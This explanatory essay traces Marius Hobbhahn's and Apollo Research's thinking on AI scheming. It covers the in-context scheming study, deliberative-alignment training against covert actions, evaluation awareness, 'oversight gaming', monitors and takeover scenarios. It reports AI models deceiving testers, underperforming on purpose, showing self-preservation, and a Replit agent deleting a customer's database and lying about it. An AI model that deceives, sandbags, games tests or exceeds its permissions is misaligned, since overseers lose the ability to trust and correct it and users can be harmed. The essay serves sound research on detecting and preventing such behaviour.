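An AI that wants money and chips will come into conflict with people, because no one else can have what it gets. If honest requests fail, deceiving people may work, and training then rewards the deception. Hobbhahn thinks any sufficiently smart agent whose goals differ from those of the people around it should at least consider scheming. He acknowledged that it could also offer those people a trade. Conflict therefore leads an AI to deceive people only when deception works better than asking or bargaining, and developers can influence that through what they reward and how carefully they check.

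Hobbhahn used an analogy to explain why also training the AI to be honest might not be enough. He imagined a hedge fund whose most profitable trades are illegal. The fund gives new traders a workshop on obeying the law and then promotes whoever makes the most money. The traders learn what to say in the workshop and how to hide the illegal trades. A trader who arrives caring only about money will treat every new safeguard as something to get around. Hobbhahn did not think models were like this trader yet.

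He worries more about language models than about older game-playing systems, because language models learn enough about the world to reason about their own training. A program trained on Atari games will never work out how its developers score it, however much computing power it gets. Some language models Apollo studied searched the computer for the program grading them.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason why AIs might not become schemers. A schemer has to keep reasoning that good performance now will serve its hidden goal later. If this extra reasoning is never used in training, it may disappear, leaving an AI that simply wants to score well. This argument works best against the AI Hobbhahn described in 2022, which behaves perfectly while it waits. In his later argument, deception earns rewards during training, so training could preserve it.

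Even so, such training might produce an AI that cheats on whatever task it is given but has no long-term plan. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models in roughly this way. It says they write the expected answers into their code or play down problems to get a better score, but their misalignment is "still somewhat incoherent". Hobbhahn largely agrees about current models. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, he said that they "don't really" scheme and that he was especially worried about what happens when labs hand their alignment research to automated researchers. The disagreement is mainly about what much longer training will produce.

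### Catastrophe through chaos

Until about the end of 2024, Hobbhahn's default picture of how AI could go wrong was close to Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", in which people gradually lose control to AIs that pursue the wrong targets and seek influence. In Hobbhahn's version, scheming played a larger part much earlier. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, published in January 2025, he described a messier scenario, like the tension of the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War.

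The danger in this scenario arises because developers can align transformative AI well enough to make it extremely useful, but don't know how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Getting from one to the other takes six months to three years. During that time, people still make many of the important decisions, but under great pressure. At least three developers are within six months of each other, and none is likely to pause voluntarily.

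Several dangers then become serious at about the same time. Countries might go to war because one is ahead in AI or seems about to be. A malicious group might use AI to create a pandemic. One company might become too powerful for any government to control, or one country might gain a decisive advantage over all the others. A misaligned AI might also take over. Hobbhahn did not know which of these would happen first, and he found that unsatisfying because the uncertainty made it hard to decide what to work on.

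Everyone in the scenario behaves understandably. Companies fear that a rival will beat them, governments want economic growth and strategic advantage, and the military puts progress ahead of safety. They all blame someone else for the race, and a misaligned AI would only need to encourage them.

In Hobbhahn's scenario, no single failure seems bad enough to justify stopping. AIs regularly try to turn off their safeguards or deceive their users, but they either don't try to seize extreme power or get caught when they do. Some failures cost money and others kill people. Developers compare these to accidents with self-driving cars and say the benefits outweigh the harm. Hobbhahn thinks they would be right about the early systems, but the critics in the scenario are worried about the more capable systems that come next.

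One commenter said this assumes there will be no warning shot, meaning an early disaster that shocks people into acting. Hobbhahn replied that by then even severe loss of life would look small beside the benefits. The commenter thought a single incident in which misaligned AI killed dozens of people would cause alarm, but conceded that the political response was hard to predict. French voters, for example, have accepted the risks of nuclear power, while German and Italian voters have not. If countries react as differently to an AI disaster, the ones that carry on may pressure the others to do the same.

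The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 don't settle this disagreement, because the commenter was talking about an incident with dozens of deaths.

Another commenter agreed that chaos was the most likely form of catastrophe but was more hopeful that people could use aligned transformative AI to align its successors. If that works, the central gap in Hobbhahn's scenario could close before superintelligence arrives. Scheming still matters so much to him because an AI that schemes while doing alignment research could undermine that work.

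Hobbhahn called chaos his median scenario for catastrophe, not for the future as a whole, and thought it plausible that AI development would go very well. He does not appear to have published a probability of catastrophe. A commenter on his 2022 post gave a probability of about 60% that, if things went badly, deceptive alignment would turn out to have been part of the problem. That figure is not an estimate of how likely things are to go badly.

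### Misaligned AI that people use anyway

In the September 2025 interview, Hobbhahn described a danger that requires no deception. An AI could seek power openly, and people might accept this because it was helping them get what they wanted. Or it might never need to lie about its goals because nobody had asked. He told 80,000 Hours that the world was on track for this "a little bit more" than he might have thought a few years earlier.

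His evidence was how people used the models they already had. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3 sometimes lied to programmers about their work, and the programmers were angry but kept using them. Similarly, Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before release and found it more capable of scheming than any earlier model it had seen, but then used it for coding because the risk seemed small compared with the benefit.

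This partly undercuts what he wrote in 2022, when he expected companies to fix visible faults because customers would dislike them. Companies do fix some: users complained about o3, OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as less deceptive, and Apollo found in its own tests that it was. But a company has a commercial reason to fix misalignment only until customers will tolerate what is left, and Hobbhahn expects companies to find that point. The amount of misalignment customers tolerate in a coding assistant could be far too much in a system that can do serious damage.

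In Hobbhahn's chaos scenario, much as in Jenner's view, safeguards mostly contain the early systems and the worst danger comes afterwards. But some scheming is normal in Hobbhahn's scenario, whereas Jenner had become less worried about early scheming.

Hobbhahn also had less faith in the written reasoning that Jenner hoped people could monitor. He said it was often very long and sometimes so strange that he could not tell whether the model was scheming.

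## How did his research priorities change, and does Apollo's work reflect them?

In 2022, Hobbhahn wanted to understand how neural networks work internally, because he thought a deceptive model could pass any behavioural test. Apollo became known mainly for behavioural tests, and by May 2026 it no longer listed an interpretability team. By then, models increasingly recognised the tests, and Apollo had begun to study how training produces deception, which is close to what Hobbhahn had set out to do in 2022.

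### Understanding networks first

In October 2022, Hobbhahn published a research agenda called *Science of Deep Learning*. Each project would start with a puzzling phenomenon such as grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training examples. Researchers would retrain the network under different conditions to learn when the phenomenon occurs, then look inside the network for the parts responsible. They would end with a hypothesis precise enough for two people to agree on an experiment that could refute it.

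He also suggested ways to test whether understanding had improved, such as asking someone to predict before training whether a network would learn a particular skill, or to find within an hour the part of a language model that deals with cars.

His safety argument was that larger models can have abilities that smaller ones lack, and deception might be one of them. Since tests might not reveal deception, researchers would need to predict a model's behaviour from how it was built and trained, much as a nuclear physicist can predict an explosion without setting one off.

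One commenter thought this was among the least useful things a safety researcher could do. The commenter argued that many academics were already trying to explain why deep learning works and hadn't settled the question, and that an answer might help people build stronger models as much as safer ones. Hobbhahn agreed that some of the work needed caution and that progress might be slow, but he saw no other way to find out which concepts models learn and under what conditions.

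### Apollo's two halves

Apollo Research's founders shared this distrust of behavioural tests. In the longer version of their May 2023 announcement, they predicted that sufficiently capable models would "fool all behavioral evaluations", so evaluators would need some access to a model's internals. Because interpretability did not yet work well enough on the most advanced models, they assigned one team to improve it and another to test behaviour, and planned to combine the two approaches later.

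Apollo Research's shorter announcement (2023) describes the behavioural half. The team planned to break deception into the abilities it requires, test for each, and offer AI companies its services as an outside auditor. The founders did not expect this to make AGI safe by itself. They hoped that reliable tests would let alignment researchers make many attempts at a problem they might otherwise have only one chance to solve.

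The interpretability team had a difficult first year. Apollo Research (2024) reported mainly negative results from one new method. The team had tried the method on large models before it was sure that it worked on small ones. It also kept its work private for six months because it feared helping people build more capable AI, and it missed outside feedback more than it had expected.

In another project, Apollo wanted to train a model with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards results however the model reaches them, and show it becoming deceptively aligned during training. This proved far too ambitious, and Apollo cut the project back to a small part of the original question.

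### Can anyone trust a test?

Behavioural tests had problems even when the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone. In *We need a Science of Evals*, published in January 2024, Hobbhahn and his colleagues at Apollo called current practice "much more an art than a science". They cited research in which small changes to a prompt's format moved a model's score by as much as 76 percentage points. Google's Gemini Ultra had just beaten GPT-4 on a well-known knowledge test, but only with one prompting method. GPT-4 came out ahead with another, and within days Microsoft had found a third that gave GPT-4 the top score by a narrow margin.

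This makes negative results hard to interpret. If testers can't get a model to do something dangerous, the model may be unable to do it, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt. Apollo wanted evaluators to work more like aircraft engineers, who can state how likely a failure is and under what conditions.

A commenter replied that aircraft are safe because engineers know what conditions the planes will fly in, whereas people use language models for almost anything. The commenter thought evaluators could achieve more for now by quickly finding frightening demonstrations than by trying to prove that a model could never do something. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), written by evaluation researchers, supported Apollo's proposal but raised the problem of "reinventing the wheel".

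Another commenter wanted Apollo to separate tests of capability (what a model can do) from tests of propensity (what it tends to do). One of the post's authors agreed that the field needed such categories, but said that both kinds of test need grounds for confidence. Of Apollo's next two big studies, one tested capability and the other tested propensity.

### The 2024 study: can models scheme?

In December 2024, Apollo published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. Apollo tested six models as agents, which could take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. Each of the six tests gave the model a reason to deceive the people in charge. Five of the six models schemed in at least one test. After scheming, OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions.

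The study mainly measured whether models are capable of scheming. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes the models as "strongly nudged to pursue a goal", so the results don't show how often a model would scheme in ordinary use.

They were still enough to change how Apollo argued about safety. Apollo had proposed three arguments a developer might make that a model is safe: that it can't scheme, that it can scheme but can't do serious harm, or that safety measures would hold even if it schemed. In Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), Hobbhahn and three colleagues wrote that developers could no longer rely on a general claim that models can't scheme. They recommended that developers monitor the written reasoning of their most capable models. They also planned to spend six months testing whether models could sabotage AI research inside a company, and then to test control measures.

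One objection to the study is that a model told to pursue a goal above everything else is only following instructions. Hobbhahn answered this in the 80,000 Hours interview by citing a version of the maths test in which models failed on purpose even though Apollo had given them no goal. He said that nobody had instructed or pressured them to underperform. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, he wrote that follow-up experiments had also shown some self-preservation that a wish to be helpful did not explain.

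Role-playing is harder to rule out. A model's training data includes many stories about AIs that protect themselves, and the model might continue such a story when a test resembles one. Hobbhahn's most useful evidence here is a case from outside the laboratory, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database and then lied about it. He called this deception rather than scheming. The incident doesn't prove what the agent's goal was, but it caused the customer a real problem whether or not the agent was role-playing.

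Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes, credited the animals with human traits and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and his colleagues saw the same habits in work on scheming and asked for more rigorous experiments. The institute had itself hired Apollo to build tests for deception, so it was not hostile to the subject.

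Their criticism is most persuasive when the evidence is a quoted passage of a model's reasoning, which may be memorable but doesn't show how common the behaviour is. It is less persuasive against the maths test, because researchers can compare a model's scores with and without a bad consequence for getting a high mark.

### Hobbhahn's priorities in January 2025

About three weeks after Apollo's update, Hobbhahn set out his priorities in *What's the short timeline plan?*. He said these were his personal opinions, not necessarily Apollo's. Given his short timelines, he assumed nobody would make a major breakthrough in alignment before AI could replace top researchers.

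He most wanted developers to keep models reasoning in words that people can follow. He thought they should accept twice the cost in normal use, and up to five times the cost when the stakes were high, to do this. They could then rely mainly on closely monitoring what models write and do. Otherwise, they would have to rely mainly on control measures that don't depend on readable reasoning.

Hobbhahn thought monitoring was cheap and neglected, and that every AI company should have a full team working on it. He also called for much more testing of propensity. Most tests so far had measured capability, and as more of them found real ability, it was becoming important to know how models would use it. He proposed searching 100 million real responses for signs of scheming.

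Hobbhahn gave fundamental interpretability a lower priority. He still wanted people to work on it, but he thought working out the fundamentals first was "too risky of a bet" if AGI was only two or three years away. He even wondered whether researchers should mostly write project proposals for AIs to carry out later. Jenner similarly worried about whether his own interpretability research could wait.

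### What became of the interpretability team

Apollo Research had more ambitious plans for interpretability than Hobbhahn's list suggests. In December 2024, it said it wanted to become a centre for this research outside the big AI companies and was looking for a large funder.

Apollo's researchers were developing a way to split a network's parameters into simple pieces. The leading methods found patterns in a network's activity, but those patterns don't directly show how the parameters produce them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) described the method. It looks for pieces that are faithful to the original network and as simple as possible, with as few as possible used for any one input.

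Lee Sharkey, who led the team, had recently left Apollo when he appeared on AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) in June. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, he now leads a team working on the same family of methods at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He was still posting new results from this work in May 2026. Heimersheim, who co-wrote the January paper, moved to the safety organisation FAR.AI. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes work on scheming, monitoring and governance, but does not mention an interpretability team.

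Apollo therefore ended up with priorities much like those in Hobbhahn's plan, but this doesn't show that his plan caused the change. Apollo may have failed to find the funder it wanted, or Sharkey's departure may have prompted the change. Hobbhahn does not appear to have published a reason.

He still saw value in looking inside models. In September 2025, he told Wiblin that he wanted many unrelated ways to detect deception, including probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. Developers would keep some of these methods out of training so that a model could not learn to defeat them. Apollo's early results suggested that probes were useful as one layer of defence but not reliable enough alone.

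### The 2025 study: can training stop it?

Apollo's 2025 study with OpenAI was mainly about propensity. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model written rules and has it reason about them before acting. The rules forbade lying, hidden aims and deliberate underperformance.

The researchers then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or failing a test on purpose. Covert actions are easier to count than scheming because the researchers don't have to establish that the model has a goal of its own.

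The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from about 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI called the training "an early method" in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

The researchers also measured evaluation awareness. The model wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment in about 2% of cases before the training and about 4% afterwards. The increase is important, since a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking. The researchers tested for this effect and found that models took covert actions less often when they believed they were in a test than when they didn't.

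The model's stated awareness of being tested can't account for most of the improvement. Covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points. If that figure and the 4% cover roughly the same tests, the 4% would explain less than a third of the fall, even if all of those cases would otherwise have been covert actions. Hobbhahn also told Wiblin that awareness probably explained only a minority of the cases. But a model might recognise a test without writing that it has, and the 4% doesn't include those cases. At worst, Hobbhahn said, the training could teach a model only to spot tests and behave well in them.

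Apollo could measure this much because OpenAI let it read the models' hidden reasoning, which Hobbhahn said no outside organisation had been able to document before.

Within five months, evaluation awareness had stopped Apollo from completing an assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo declined to give a formal judgement in February 2026. According to Anthropic's safety report, the model had mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without lengthy further experiments.

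Capability tests suffer less from this problem. A model that knows it is being tested could hide an ability by underperforming, but that knowledge alone can't make it succeed at a difficult task, so a high score is still informative. Around the same time, Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, and beat the human baseline. Apollo had planned these tests in December 2024.

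Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness had already affected the results of alignment tests. "Metagaming" means reasoning about the test or the training instead of only about the task. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a safety test but wrongly decides that the testers will reward it for obeying dangerous instructions. In some scenarios the reasoning became so elaborate that researchers could not tell whether the model thought it was in a test. Simple percentages like the 2% and 4% are then hard to calculate and even harder to interpret.

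### From testing models to studying training

Hobbhahn had told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the best time for a very large research programme on the science of scheming was "immediately". Models were just capable enough to show the behaviour but not yet good at hiding it, and he feared that this period would soon end.

In May 2026, Apollo made such a programme its main line of research on scheming and made evals its second priority. It explained that tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It wanted to know whether training will give future models misaligned preferences by default, and whether attempts to train those preferences away will fail. In 2022, Hobbhahn had asked for ways to predict what a network will learn before anyone trains it. Apollo was also returning to the question it had found too large in its first year, but it now had examples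 of the behaviour from real training runs.

One part of this research is about whether misalignment gets worse as developers train models on longer tasks. Apollo Research suspects that such training may push models toward subtle deception, manipulation, rule-breaking and the pursuit of resources. Hobbhahn's account of how scheming arises depends on such an effect, which he had predicted but not observed.

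Apollo also found that models can begin to reason at length about oversight during training, without being deliberately taught to, and that they appear more aligned when they do. It fears that with enough reinforcement learning, capable models may come to routinely tailor their behavior to oversight, which it calls "oversight gaming". It wants to know when this begins, how to detect it and how it affects alignment training. Detection will become harder if models' written reasoning becomes less readable or stops reflecting why they act.

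Tests of current models are still useful in this research. Apollo needs to observe several models to tell a pattern they all share from a quirk of one, and it uses what it learns about training to design better tests.

Monitoring is the part of Apollo's work that most closely follows Hobbhahn's January 2025 priorities. Apollo now has a team that builds monitors for coding agents and a product, Watcher, that can block an agent's actions or steer the agent back to its task. In 2023, the founders were wary of selling safety products because commercial incentives might conflict with their mission, but they left the possibility open if they could find a product that improved safety.

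Apollo has also sought deeper access to the companies whose models it tests. Hobbhahn told senators in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Evaluators who can follow a model through training and see how company staff use it don't have to rely only on tests the model may recognise. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, published on 16 November, Apollo described a four-month arrangement with OpenAI in which six evaluators examine training, evals and internal use, and publish reports.

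In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, published on 1 October, Apollo Research had argued that evaluators need deep and persistent access to verify the claims in a developer's safety case. A four-month pilot cannot by itself provide persistent access.
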